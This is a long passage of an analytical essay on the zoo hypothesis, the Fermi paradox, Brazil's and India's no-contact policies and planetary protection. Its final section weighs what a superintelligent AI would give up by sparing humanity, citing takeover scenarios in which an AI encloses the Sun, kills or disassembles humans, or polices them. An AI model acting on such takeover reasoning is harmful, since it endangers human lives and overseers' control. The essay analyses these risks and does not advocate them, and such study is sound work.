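One of Schulze-Makuch's two reasons for favoring the zoo hypothesis is the Copernican principle, which holds that humans do not occupy a privileged position in the cosmos. He thinks this makes it very hard to believe that they are the only advanced civilization. But as a reader of Centauri Dreams' *Life Elsewhere?* (2024) points out, the principle requires only that life be equally probable wherever conditions are the same, and that probability could still be tiny. The article itself adds that humans are not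 typical in every respect. About three-quarters of stars are red dwarfs, and only 7% are in the Sun's class.

His other reason is the number of unidentified anomalous phenomena, the current official name for UFOs. He admits that no true scientific argument can start from such reports, but thinks there are too many to ignore. Crawford replies that the link between the phenomena and extraterrestrials is only an assumption, with no persuasive evidence to support it. If visitors were here now, the Galaxy would also have to be densely populated, which nothing else suggests.

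The two have bet a bottle of whiskey on whether anyone will find convincing evidence of technological life elsewhere within 15 years, or by about 2039. The result may not settle their disagreement, because a stray radio signal from a civilization that had never heard of Earth would win Schulze-Makuch the bottle without supporting either the zoo hypothesis or extreme rarity. Schulze-Makuch is also betting that the zoo's keepers can be detected, whereas Ball predicted that humans would never find them. Schulze-Makuch expects that even sophisticated keepers will have accidents, and that better telescopes will eventually reveal their home worlds.

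### A duller galaxy

Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, proposes a third explanation, which he calls radical mundanity. He assumes that technology reaches a limit not very far beyond the present human level, so nobody builds structures around stars or runs powerful beacons for millions of years. He also assumes that the Galaxy contains a modest number of civilizations near that limit. His rough estimate is about 100,000, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale between 1 and the roughly ten billion stars that are not red dwarfs.

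Corbet also has to explain why none of these civilizations filled the Galaxy with robotic probes. He suggests boredom and fear. Each new civilization the probes met would be much like the last, while the danger of releasing vast numbers of intelligent machines would remain. If a civilization lost interest after meeting 100 others, it would have explored only 0.1% of the Galaxy. Probes moving at a thousandth of the speed of light would take about 1.85 million years to do this and would travel some 1,800 light-years from home.

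But these numbers undermine his conclusion. If 100,000 civilizations each explore 0.1% of the Galaxy, Earth should lie in the territory of about 100 of them. Yet Corbet says that an artifact in the Solar System would disprove his hypothesis. The hypothesis works better in another case he considers, where civilizations usually pick up one another's stray radio signals first and never send probes. Even then, every civilization must behave this way, which Corbet calls perhaps the weakest link in his argument. His argument against human uniqueness is again the Copernican one.

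Mundanity has the advantage that observation could soon refute it. Corbet expects that the radio telescopes now under construction, or those of the next generation or two, may detect leakage from an ordinary civilization. He rejects the zoo hypothesis as too extreme but has not shown it to be false.

### How much silence to expect

Humans may have detected no alien signals simply because they have listened for such a short time. In *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, Spahn and Teufl (2026) calculate the probability that a signal would have reached Earth by now. In their model, life on each habitable planet moves at random between four stages: no life, primitive life, intelligent life, and a "Space Age" in which it can send and detect signals. Earth has been in its Space Age for about 65 years, so a planet 200 light-years away can have made contact only if it was in its Space Age at some time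 between 265 and 200 years ago.

The model also includes a detection radius because signals weaken with distance. Spahn and Teufl consider a radius of a few hundred light-years generous. Their formula for the density of stars gives about 2.1 million stars within 500 light-years, or roughly 0.002% of a galaxy of 100 billion.

They then drew the unknown quantities at random many times. Even if habitable planets are common, the median probability of contact was below 42%. It fell below 6% when they assumed that life usually takes about 4.5 billion years to reach its Space Age, as it did on Earth. On that assumption, we should expect silence.

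This model, however, includes no interstellar travel. It explains the lack of signals but not why Earth was never colonized, the problem Hart and Crawford raised, so the two facts need separate tests.

### Looking for probes

*On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System* gives a formula for how much a fruitless search should reassure anyone. Let f be the fraction of a region that people have searched finely enough to notice a probe of 1 to 10 meters, and let Θ be the odds, before the search, that the region contains none. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the region is empty becomes

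P(empty) = Θ / (Θ + 1 − f)

With even odds at the start, Θ is 1. The paper's estimates of search coverage, which date from 2011, then give:

| Region | Fraction searched finely enough | Probability that it contains no probe |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 70–100% | 77–100% |
| Moon | at most 50% | at most 67% |
| Mars | at most 10% | at most 53% |
| Asteroid belt and Kuiper belt | at most 0.1% | about 50% |

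The even odds are arbitrary. Someone who was 99% sure that the Moon held no probe would become 99.5% sure after a search of half its surface found nothing. A photograph is a weak test, because a 10-meter satellite looks much like a 10-meter boulder. *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System* therefore suggests checking lunar maps for spots with an unusual temperature or chemical composition.

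These searches test only the paper's testable form of the zoo hypothesis, in which the probes are not hidden, so it is hardly a zoo by the stricter definition. Finding such a probe would refute the idea that humans are the first technological species, but it would also suggest that the probe's owner did not mind being discovered. A thorough search that found nothing would rule out only careless visitors, because careful ones could have hidden their probes.

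Whether the zoo hypothesis can be tested depends on how powerful the keepers are assumed to be. Cambias argues that a civilization able to run a zoo across interstellar distances must give off heat, radio waves and laser light, and that the farther away it lives, the larger and brighter it must be. It would also have to warn other travelers off, and humans might intercept the warning. Keepers with ordinary limits would therefore leave traces. If their powers are unlimited, no observation can count for or against the hypothesis.

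### Dust that a quarantine would not stop

Debris from other civilizations might reach Earth whatever the keepers wanted. In the 1990s the astronomer Alexey Arkhipov suggested that any spacefaring civilization produces debris, and that starlight would push the finest particles into interstellar space. Some would drift into the Solar System and settle on the Moon. Crawford notes that the keepers might be unable to stop these particles, which could come from civilizations that died out long ago.

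Pinault, Lacki and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* that tough grains of this dust, about 0.3 micrometers in radius and carried by interstellar gas, could last between 100 million and a billion years and travel thousands of light-years. Most would strike the Moon too fast to survive intact, but a small fraction would arrive slowly enough. The lunar surface has been collecting them for about 4 billion years with little chemical change. The plan is to use image-recognition software to pick out odd grains for laboratory examination.

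Pinault and colleagues calculate that if a cubic meter of lunar soil contained no such grain, Sun-like stars cannot typically have shed more than about a tenth of an Earth mass of durable artificial dust over the Galaxy's history. That is roughly the mass of Mars, or about 250 times the mass of the asteroid belt. The limit is an average over all Sun-like stars, so if one in ten had hosted a civilization, as in Crawford's optimistic calculation, each civilization could have scattered an Earth mass of dust without being detected. One cubic meter would therefore rule out only widespread industries that shed enormous amounts of dust. A larger sample should tighten the limit roughly in proportion, so ruling out civilizations that ground up an asteroid belt's worth of material at every Sun-like star would take about 250 cubic meters.

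A positive result would be far more informative than a negative one. Even one grain of clearly artificial alloy from another star would show that someone else had built things in space. That would weaken the main rival to the zoo hypothesis, the view that technological civilizations are rare, though it would not show that anyone was protecting Earth.

Keepers could not easily hide living planets either. Crawford suggests that if telescopes find many rich biospheres but no technology, humans might suspect that someone is concealing the technology. But the same observation would fit a galaxy in which complex life seldom develops technology. He thinks only probes sent to those planets might settle the question. In 2024 he and Schulze-Makuch were more hopeful and thought humanity might tell the two options apart within half a century.

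### Asking the watchers

João Pedro de Magalhães, a biologist then at the University of Liverpool, proposed a more direct test in *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis*. Anyone watching humanity is presumably monitoring its radio and television, so he would use ordinary broadcasts to invite the watchers to reply. In the message, humans would mention the zoo hypothesis, say that they want contact as soon as possible, and explain that they may need help to survive. Many stations would repeat it in several languages, preferably at the ultra-high frequencies that escape most easily into space. The watchers could answer on the same channels.

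De Magalhães sees little risk that these signals would alert anyone hostile, because they would reveal nothing that existing broadcasts don't, and watchers who already know about Earth could have attacked long ago.

A reply would settle the matter, but silence would be only weak evidence against the hypothesis. Estimates of how far away anyone could detect such broadcasts range from about 25 to 100 light-years, so a reply might take up to two centuries. The watchers might also be waiting for some other milestone. Suppose the watchers, if they exist, have a 5% chance of answering an invitation. Someone who gave the zoo hypothesis a 10% probability should then lower it to about 9.5% after hearing nothing. The argument for trying anyway is that the experiment costs almost nothing.

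### What human survival is evidence of

Earth has survived for billions of years without defenses, but this doesn't prove that the strong are inclined to spare the weak. A small example shows how strongly it supports that conclusion. Suppose that civilizations able to reach Earth are either rare, in which case none ever came, or common, in which case at least one did. Suppose also that either all such civilizations spare inhabited planets or some take them, and that the four combinations are equally likely at the start.

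| | Before considering survival | After considering survival |
|---|---|---|
| Rare, and all would spare | 25% | 33% |
| Rare, and some would take | 25% | 33% |
| Common, and all spare | 25% | 33% |
| Common, and some take | 25% | 0% |

Our survival rules out only the last combination, in which the strong are common and do not spare the weak. This raises the probability that the strong spare the weak from 50% to 67%, and the probability that they are rare by the same amount. If the probability that they are common was only 10% to begin with, the probability that they spare the weak rises from 50% to 53%.

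Even odds of universal restraint are generous, given how many civilizations would have to agree. If its prior probability is 1% and civilizations are as likely to be common as rare, finding Earth untaken raises the probability of universal restraint to only 2% and that of rarity to 99%. This is essentially Crawford's position. The stronger the reasons to doubt that every civilization would obey one rule, the more an untaken Earth suggests that no other civilizations are nearby.

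There is also a selection effect, because humans would not be here to ask the question if someone had taken Earth two billion years ago. Imagine 1,000 planets that would each produce a technological species if left alone. If the galaxy's civilizations spare such planets, all 1,000 species appear. If they take the planets but overlook one in ten, 100 species appear. In both cases, every native species finds that nobody has taken its planet.

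What humans should conclude depends on a disputed question about how to reason from one's own existence. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) defines the two main answers. On the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from the observers who actually exist. If only native species count as observers, they are certain to find their home planet untaken in either galaxy, so finding it untaken is not evidence and the odds stay even. On the self-indication assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all possible observers. The sparing galaxy has ten times as many native species, so its probability rises from 50% to 91%. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* considers both assumptions and an approach based on decision theory.

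In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues against the claim that people's inferences from the historical record are biased because nobody could have survived to observe some catastrophes. The philosopher John Leslie's example of a firing squad gives this argument some intuitive support. If every marksman misses, the prisoner would be right to suspect that they missed on purpose, even though he could not have lived to see them hit. If the same reasoning applies to Earth, human survival counts as ordinary evidence. But unlike the prisoner, who knows there was a firing squad, humans do not know that anyone ever came near Earth.

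Anyone who discounts human survival as evidence that advanced civilizations are merciful must, to be consistent, also discount it as evidence that they are rare. This somewhat weakens Hart's argument from the absence of settlers, so the case for rarity depends more on the empty sky. Selection affects that evidence less, because humans could exist and see a large civilization in the distance unless it was spreading almost as fast as its own light. A civilization that started a million light-years away would be visible from Earth for 9 million years before it arrived if it spread at a tenth of the speed of light, but for only about 110,000 years if it spread at nine-tenths.

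*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) explains how the sky could look empty even if expanding civilizations exist. If these civilizations spread very fast, most species that could have seen them coming would already have been replaced. The model excludes a zoo from the start, because it defines such civilizations as visibly changing every region they control.

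### What astronomy can say about motives

No civilization has taken Earth, which is evidence against powerful civilizations both having been common nearby and including some that take whatever they find. But we can't infer why Earth was left alone, because it would look the same whether its neighbors were kind, curious, frightened, bored or absent.

Some discoveries, such as an ancient probe on the Moon, would narrow the possible explanations. A probe would show that a civilization had reached the Solar System and left Earth to its inhabitants, so rarity could no longer explain why Earth was left alone. But a single probe might come from a civilization that could not settle here, and the selection effect would still apply.

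Other planets would provide better evidence, since humans would exist whatever had happened there. Suppose astronomers found ten stars surrounded by huge engineering works, each with a flourishing wild planet. Those would be ten cases of restraint that no selection effect could explain. If the planets were instead ruined but showed signs of past life, they would be ten cases in which a civilization had not shown restraint.

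Nobody has yet confirmed a star with such works. Ivliev notes that this suggests loud, galaxy-wide civilizations are rare or absent but does not rule out machines that expand quietly. The silence therefore provides no examples of how machine civilizations treat living planets, so an estimate of how a digital civilization would treat humans has to come mainly from other evidence. Anyone who thinks civilizations able to reach Earth are probably rare should change that estimate by at most a few percentage points because none has taken Earth.

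## How humans have treated isolated peoples and other worlds

Humans are the only stronger party whose restraint anyone has been able to study. For most of history, stronger peoples showed little restraint toward weaker ones. But in recent decades a few governments have chosen to leave some isolated peoples alone, and since the 1960s space scientists have set limits on the microbes that spacecraft may carry to planets where life might exist. Records show why people adopted these policies, what they gave up to follow them and how they broke them.

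### Brazil's no-contact policy

Until 1987, Brazil's agency for Indigenous affairs, FUNAI, sent frontiersmen called sertanistas to contact isolated peoples in the Amazon, often to clear the way for roads and dams. Indigenous Peoples in Brazil's *Isolated groups* reports that the Panará numbered about 400 before contact in 1973, which came ahead of a new highway, and 87 when officials moved them to the Xingu Indigenous Park. It also reports that another highway went through the land of the Waimiri Atroari, whose numbers fell from about 3,000 to 500.

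In June 1987, the sertanista Sydney Possuelo brought his colleagues together to discuss these deaths. According to Pulitzer Center's *Is Brazil Prepared for a 'Decade of Contacts' with Emerging Tribes?* (2015), they agreed that contact was inherently damaging and that FUNAI should make it only when a group faced extinction. Otherwise, the agency should map each group's territory, have it legally recognized, and keep out loggers, miners and settlers. FUNAI adopted the plan, and other countries copied it.

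The sertanistas, Brazil's field agents for isolated indigenous peoples, turned to non-contact to prevent harm, which is also the most common ethical reason for non-contact in the zoo hypothesis. But they did so only after years of making contact themselves and watching people die.

Brazil's policy toward isolated peoples combines non-appropriation with non-contact, but it does not try to hide outsiders from them. FUNAI's field teams look for abandoned camps and leave everything in place, so that the owners will know the visitors meant no harm. Isolated people also watch outsiders, and some have learned villagers' names before approaching them.

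The policy is cheap to run. In 2014 the government approved 2.77 million reais ($1.15 million) for finding and protecting isolated groups, about one dollar in every two million of Brazil's economic output. FUNAI had asked for five times as much. The agency needed 30 frontier posts and 14 specialized field teams, but had 15 posts and two teams.

The larger cost of protecting an isolated group is its land, which the state can no longer auction to developers once it has recognized the group's territory. Mongabay's *Brazil marks borders for isolated Indigenous group in the Amazon after decades* (2026) reports that FUNAI agents spent 60 days in June and July 2026 marking the boundary of 411,000 hectares for the Kawahiva. That is about 0.05% of Brazil.

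Antenor Vaz, who wrote FUNAI's procedures for protecting isolated groups, thinks the system has weakened because of demand for land. He told the Pulitzer Center that the government had ratified 118 Indigenous territories of all kinds between 1995 and 2002 and 81 between 2003 and 2010, but only 11 from 2011 to mid-2015. A government spokesman replied that the number naturally falls as fewer claims remain. That may partly explain the decline, but it doesn't explain the unstaffed posts.

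### How many people die after contact

Disease typically kills more than 80% of a newly contacted people in the Brazilian Amazon, according to *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025), a report by the Indigenous rights campaign group Survival International. *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) found much lower death rates for single epidemics. It covers 117 epidemics in 59 societies between 1875 and 2008, which together killed more than 11,000 people. The median epidemic killed 18% of the population within a year and the average was 25%, but individual epidemics ranged from under 1% to 97%.

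The two sources are compatible because epidemics recurred about every seven years on average. Six epidemics that each killed a quarter of the population would leave only 18% of it if no births made up the losses. Some peoples lost a similar share much faster. *The Articulation of the Indigenous Peoples of Brazil* lists the Nambikwara, who lost 90% of their population in eight years, and the Xokleng of Santa Catarina, who lost at least 73.5% in two. The records may understate the toll, since a people that died out before anyone counted it would not appear in them.

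Later epidemics were less deadly. Walker and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of a population that dies in an epidemic year:

m = 0.26e^(−0.036t)

Here t is the number of years since peaceful contact, so the death rate halves about every 19 years. The death rate also fell over the twentieth century, regardless of how recent the contact was. A second model that includes both trends gives a death rate of 24% for contacts in 1963 and predicts 10% for a contact in 2015. The prediction is rough, because the curve explains only 19% of the variation between epidemics and four of the 117 happened after 2000.

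Populations that survived the first epidemics usually recovered, growing by nearly 4% a year within a decade of contact. Walker and colleagues take this as a reason for optimism about future contacts, if doctors are there from the start.

### North Sentinel Island

The Sentinelese live on an island of about 60 square kilometers in the Andaman Sea and have refused contact for centuries. Indian officials used to visit with coconuts and other gifts but gave up in the 1990s. The law now bars outsiders from the island, as de Paula explains in the travel article *Ilha Sentinela do Norte* (2026). Much as in Brazil, the reasons are that outsiders could bring disease and that the inhabitants have made clear they don't want visitors.

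India would risk breaking its own rule against contact if it tried to count the Sentinelese. Daily Thanthi (2026), a Tamil newspaper, describes the count as a challenge for the central government because the islanders warn people off with bows and spears.

Those weapons are part of the enforcement. In 2018 the islanders killed an American missionary who had tried repeatedly to reach them, according to the Latin America Bureau. Another American, aged 25, landed on an isolated tribe's island to show its people modern life and left a can of cola. Hashmonai (2026) reports for the Israeli broadcaster Reshet 13 that he spent three weeks in an Indian jail and regrets nothing. India can punish such visitors, but only after they have had the chance to infect someone. One careless visitor could harm the islanders more than a mining company that stayed offshore.

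India gives up very little by keeping the ban, because the island is small and the country has no pressing use for it. India has been less protective of Great Nicobar, an island in the same territory, where it plans a huge industrial port. Most of the island's Shompen people also avoid outsiders, and Survival International warns that the project could wipe them out. In Mongabay's *India’s isolated island tribes need autonomy to survive rising threats, says scholar* (2026), the researcher Manish Chandi says illegal fishing and misguided welfare programs also endanger the territory's tribes.

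The comparison suggests that India protects isolated people when their land is of little use to it. But two islands are too few to prove this, and they differ in other ways. For example, the Shompen have Nicobarese neighbors, while the Sentinelese have their island to themselves.

### Who remains and what threatens them

Survival International counts at least 196 uncontacted peoples and groups in ten countries, 124 of them in Brazil. By 2015, FUNAI had confirmed only 26 isolated groups in Brazil and had signs of up to 78 more. Part of the difference comes from the standard of proof, since confirming a group's existence can take years of searching for camps and tools. The delay is dangerous because people who want the land sometimes deny that anyone lives there.

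The report also estimates how many of the 196 groups face each threat:

| Threat | Groups affected |
|---|---|
| Logging | nearly 65% |
| Mining | more than 40% |
| Drug trafficking gangs | more than 30% |
| Agribusiness | more than 20% |
| Government-sponsored infrastructure | at least 38 groups (19%) |
| Missionaries | more than one in six |

A group can face several threats at once. Survival International expects more than 90 groups to disappear within ten years if the activities that threaten them continue. This is a campaigner's forecast, but the threats are easy to document.

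Many of the people behind these threats are breaking the law, and some have driven off those who enforce it. In 2011, FUNAI abandoned a base on the Xinane River after heavily armed drug traffickers surrounded it. Governments also undermine their own policies. Hart doubted that many civilizations would all follow one rule, and in Brazil even the branches of a single state do not. The government sponsors roads, dams and railways that endanger at least 28 groups there.

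Outside pressure sometimes discourages companies from intruding on isolated peoples. About 500 Hongana Manyawa live without contact on the Indonesian island of Halmahera, where companies mine nickel. The companies had known about them for at least a dozen years, according to Survival International, which began a public campaign in 2023. One major partner has since withdrawn under the threat of bad publicity, but mining in the forest continues.

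On November 16, 2026, about 20 isolated Awá people approached a government post and a Guajajara village in the Brazilian state of Maranhão. They asked for yams and took them back into the forest, according to the Associated Press' *A group of isolated Indigenous people in Brazil was seen* (2026). *Uncontacted Indigenous tribe makes a rare request for food* (Rao, 2026) reports that members of the group kept appearing over the following days.

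Nobody knows why the isolated Awá came. The Awá of this territory had not come so close to outsiders in decades, according to Sarah Shenker of Survival International, quoted in Mongabay's *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous Awá people in Brazil exposes vulnerability* (2026). Guajajara leaders thought some of the children and older people looked very thin, although water and game are normally plentiful in November. Loggers and hunters have been entering the forest for many years, and some of the Guajajara who patrol it have been killed.

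FUNAI activated a contingency plan and sent staff and health workers. The government repeated that it would not encourage contact and that the Awá should decide for themselves. Giving them yams was consistent with this policy, which lets an isolated people end its isolation or ask for help while remaining isolated. Zookeepers who hid from humans could not offer humans that choice. But the Awá may not have chosen freely if they came because others had ruined the forest that fed them.

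### The argument over controlled contact

Walker and Hill (2015), in *Protecting isolated tribes*, an editorial in *Science*, argued that governments should stop leaving isolated peoples alone. They were concerned that these peoples already meet outsiders occasionally, and that each meeting can bring disease with no doctor present. They therefore recommended controlled contact, in which a prepared team approaches a group and stays to provide food and medical treatment around the clock. ASU News' *Controlled contact key to protecting isolated tribes* reports that they considered the hands-off policy unethical under present conditions.

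Kim Hill's study with Walker and Sattenspiel describes several contacts he had seen himself. When a band of 25 Northern Ache in Paraguay came into contact in 1978, missionaries and anthropologists gave them antibiotics and food, and only one died of a contact-related cause. None of the 35 Ache at Puerto Barra, where a missionary family stayed permanently, died of such a cause. But in Peru, missionaries cared for the Yora for up to six months and then took a furlough, and dozens of people died within weeks. Many Ache had died in 1975 when another group of missionaries went on vacation.

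*Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?* says that a contacted group has reasonable long-term prospects if its population stays above about 30 to 50 people.

Critics objected to controlled contact both in practice and in principle. *Isolated tribes* (2015), a letter to *Science*, called a flawless contact implausible and predicted that oil companies, loggers and governments would take over the process to reach the resources. Survival International's *A Dangerous Controversy* argued that the contacts Walker and Hill held up as examples had been catastrophic. *Scientists Must Let World's Most Isolated Tribes Make Own Decisions* (2015), by the journalist David Hill in the *Guardian*, argued that controlled contact would violate isolated peoples' rights as well as endanger them.

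Forest Peoples Programme's *Controlled contact or leave them alone?* appeals to self-determination and questions the assumption that isolated people would welcome contact if they knew that nobody would enslave or massacre them. Some Indigenous people who have lived both ways reject it. Wamaxuá Awá, who grew up in the forest and now lives outside it, says he would tell any uncontacted Awá he met that there is nothing for them outside. Davi Kopenawa, a Yanomami shaman and leader, writes in the foreword to Survival International's report that uncontacted peoples chose their homes and have enough to eat. He thinks they need the authorities to protect their land. A campaigning organization selected these statements, but they are directly relevant to what isolated people might want.

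Setting rights aside for a moment, the medical dispute turns on two probabilities. Suppose that a controlled contact kills 2% of a group if the carers stay and 25% if they leave, and that an unplanned contact also kills 25%. Let p be the chance that the carers leave and a the chance of an unplanned contact if nobody intervenes. Controlled contact then causes fewer deaths when

a > 0.08 + 0.92p

If the carers have a 30% chance of leaving, the chance of unplanned contact would have to be above about 36%. Walker and Hill were probably right that the chance of unplanned contact is high for many groups. But their examples also show how easily carers leave, and a government that gives FUNAI a fifth of the budget it requests may not pay doctors to stay in the forest for decades.

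Brazil's experience with the Xinane in 2014 supports both sides. They came out of the forest after surviving an attack by outsiders, and some of them soon began coughing. A doctor, Douglas Rodrigues, arrived about a week later, but by then they had gone back into the forest and might have carried the infection home. Rodrigues found and treated them, and they recovered. He later vaccinated their families. He thought the virus happened to be mild.

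That case is a strong argument for having medical teams ready, which doesn't require anyone to seek contact. The teams would reduce deaths from unplanned contact, which would weaken the argument for controlled contact, and isolated peoples would still decide for themselves whether to make contact. The teams would not help a group that met loggers far from any post and told nobody.

### Keeping other worlds clean

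Nobody has found life on another planet, but the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already requires states to explore other worlds without harmfully contaminating them. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, maintains a policy to help states comply. The current version, COSPAR (2026), was approved in November 2025 and then replaced the 2024 version.

If a Mars lander will neither search for life nor enter a region where microbes might grow, its surfaces may carry at most 300,000 bacterial spores in total and an average of at most 300 per square meter. A lander that searches for life faces far stricter limits, as low as 30 spores on the whole craft or on the parts that handle samples. To count the spores, technicians heat samples from the craft's surfaces to 80°C for 15 minutes and see what still grows over the next three days.

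The main change in 2026 concerns icy worlds, such as the moons Europa and Enceladus. By default, a mission must show that the chance of carrying a living organism into any environment warmer than −28°C within 1,000 years is below one in 10,000. No known organism from Earth can reproduce at lower temperatures. The limit applies to each mission separately, so a thousand missions that just met it would together have almost a 10% chance of contaminating such an environment.

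COSPAR's motive differs from FUNAI's. Its policy protects the scientific study of how life began, and protects Earth from whatever a returning spacecraft might bring back. COSPAR states that it does not protect other worlds "for their own sake". Kuiper and Morris gave a similar reason for extraterrestrial silence, that contact would spoil something worth learning. Both reasons for restraint lapse when there is nothing left to learn. COSPAR's policy treats contamination as a major concern only during a "period of biological exploration", which for Mars lasts 50 years from a spacecraft's launch. If Mars has microbes, this motive would not protect them once biologists had finished studying them.

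The rules also permit a good deal of appropriation. Spacecraft may land on Mars, drill into it and bring samples back to Earth, provided they are clean enough, and most missions to small bodies such as asteroids need no controls on the microbes they carry. Cleaning and testing take time and money, but the rules seldom prevent a mission. The chair of the planetary protection panel wrote that the policy should enable exploration and "not prohibit it" (COSPAR, 2025).

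COSPAR cannot punish anyone, because its policy is voluntary. The treaty makes states responsible for authorizing and supervising private companies, but a state that wants its companies to reach Mars first may not supervise them strictly. In 2019 the privately built Israeli lander Beresheet crashed on the Moon carrying thousands of dried tardigrades, microscopic animals that a private foundation had added to the cargo. The harm was probably slight because the Moon is so hostile to life, but the episode showed how easily a small group can send organisms to another world.

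Astronauts would make the policy much harder to follow. COSPAR says its goals should not be relaxed for a crewed mission to Mars, but concedes that the crew could not keep everything inside closed systems and that nobody could specify in advance all the microbes they would bring. A human body carries trillions of them. Robots could first examine the landing site, and the crew could avoid the places most likely to support life. But a permanent settlement, which SpaceX has long wanted to build, would spread microbes for as long as people lived there. Humans have kept Mars fairly clean during the decades when they were unable to move there, and it will be harder to keep clean once they can.

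### What a few human cases can show

India leaves the Sentinelese alone even though they could not stop its navy, and one such case is enough to refute the claim that the powerful always take what they can. But these cases of restraint are almost no evidence of how often the powerful behave this way, because they were picked from a history full of conquest. They are also not independent, since they all come from one species within one lifetime, and Brazil's policy served as a model for its neighbors.

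The peoples still isolated in 1987 were unusual. Settlers had already taken most of the land they wanted in the Americas, and the remaining isolated peoples tended to live where few outsiders had yet found a reason to go. This is partly why Brazil has given up little by protecting them. A digital civilization that began on Earth would first have to decide whether to leave humans land that it wanted for itself.

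Differences within each case are more informative than the existence of the policies. Protection seems to weaken when the land becomes valuable, when its guards lose their funding, or when a few individuals ignore the rule. This can happen without the stronger society as a whole becoming hostile. It also depends little on human psychology, so it could happen in any society with competing members and limited budgets.

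It is harder to judge how long the policies might last. Brazil's is 39 years old. If the chance of repeal is unknown but the same every year, and all values of that chance are considered equally likely at the start, a policy that has lasted n years has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) of lasting another m. Brazil's policy would then have about a 51% chance of lasting another 39 years and a 4% chance of lasting another thousand. These assumptions are crude, since a policy may become more secure as people get used to it, but a few decades of good conduct are very weak evidence about the next thousand years.

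The motives may not carry over to digital minds either. FUNAI's sertanistas were horrified by the deaths of other human beings, whereas scientists protect possible Martian microbes for the sake of research. Digital minds might have either motive for protecting humans, or neither. They would also lack the strongest reason for avoiding contact in the Amazon, because software does not spread diseases such as measles. A human reserve would still need protected land, which governments have found the hardest part of these policies to maintain.

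## What a human reserve would cost a digital civilization and whether slight concern would pay for it

Brazil has marked out about 0.05% of its territory for the Kawahiva. A digital civilization that had spread through the Solar System could leave humans all of Earth by giving up a far smaller share of what it owned. Several writers on AI risk have tried to estimate that share. They roughly agree on the number but disagree about whether having to give up so little would help humans.

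### The permanent cost

Earth catches very little of the Sun's light. The light spreads over a sphere whose radius d is Earth's distance from the Sun, about 150 million kilometers, and the planet blocks a disc of radius R, about 6,400 kilometers. The share that falls on Earth is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d² ≈ 0.00000000045

or 4.5 parts in ten billion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), imagines a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that surrounds the Sun with energy collectors. To keep daylight on Earth, it would have to leave a gap in them and lose that share of its income. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a French businessman with $170 billion, for $77.

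Earth would need the gap in the collectors more for light than for warmth. If an AI enclosed the Sun with collectors inside Earth's orbit, the planet might stay warm, because the collectors would have to release as heat nearly all the energy they absorbed. Nate Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), expects Earth's living things to freeze instead. Either way, Earth would be dark, and plants cannot grow on infrared radiation.

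People could survive on much less than Earth's present sunlight. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky calculates that 800 gigawatts would keep everyone alive, about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight reaching Earth. Crops turn only about 1% of the light they receive into food, which raises the requirement a hundredfold, to a level still below a thousandth of that sunlight.

A digital civilization that reached other stars would permanently give up almost nothing by leaving humans the entire Solar System. *Sanctuary for Humans* estimates that the Solar System is one part in 10^24 of what such a civilization could reach.

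### The cost of delay

A reserve would be much more expensive at the start, when the land, mines and power stations that humans use would be a large part of everything available. Suppose that a digital economy doubles in size every T months, and that it leaves humans a fraction f of the resources it could otherwise use. It will take longer to reach any given size, and the delay is

D = T × log₂(1 / (1 − f))

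A digital civilization that leaves humans half of the available resources falls behind by one doubling time, and one that leaves them 90% falls behind by 3.3. If its economy doubled every month, it would lose one month or a little over three, and then grow as fast as before.

Keeping Earth livable would also limit industry on its surface. Humans now use about 20 terawatts. Using sixty times as much would release heat equal to 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs, enough to warm the planet by a degree or two. An economy doubling every month would reach that level in six months. After that, it would have to move its heavy industry into space or let the climate deteriorate. In a comment on Soares's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano says he thinks this kind of damage is a more plausible threat to humans than an AI enclosing the Sun.

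Even a very patient civilization loses resources by waiting, because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies are moving permanently out of reach. If the resources it can reach shrink by one part in 5 billion a year, a month's delay loses it one part in 60 billion. This falls within Christiano's guess that an AI would gain between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion of its resources by killing humans. He thinks keeping Earth livable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year, but that people who expect AI to advance extremely suddenly should guess hours or days.

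Unlike the permanent loss, the loss from delay does not become a smaller share of the total as the reachable universe gets larger. A month's delay would forfeit the same fraction of a billion galaxies as of a thousand. On these assumptions, that is about 17 trillion times as much as giving up the Solar System forever would forfeit, so almost all of the loss from keeping a human reserve would come in the first few months or years. Before it had abundant resources, a digital civilization would have to decide whether to accept this loss.

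Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), also expects a delay of probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. He distinguishes three ways of keeping people alive:

| What the AI preserves | Greenblatt's rough cost, as a share of long-run resources | Would this be a human reserve? |
|---|---|---|
| A livable Earth | Probably less than one billionth | Yes |
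| Biological humans in shelters on a ruined Earth | Less than preserving Earth | Barely |
| Humans as uploads only | Perhaps one trillionth or less | No |

An AI might therefore care enough to keep people alive in some form, but not enough to leave them the planet.

The AI would also have to guard the reserve. Soares points out that people who had built one superintelligence might build another. He thinks it would be easier to take humanity apart than to watch everyone well enough to prevent this. Carl Shulman replied that several superintelligent police for every human would use little compared with the humans' own bodies. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* similarly argues that guarding humanity would take only a fraction of the resources left to humanity. Both arguments apply to an AI that is already secure. A weaker one might have to divert machines it needed elsewhere to watch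 people, or might fear losing control altogether.

### Why a low price is not a motive

Yudkowsky was answering a popular argument that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. His reply is that Arnault could easily give a stranger $77 but has no reason to. His whole fortune would cover only about 2.2 billion such gifts, and there are many more things than that to spend $77 on. An AI that can use more energy and has no interest in humans does slightly better by closing the gap that lets sunlight reach Earth.

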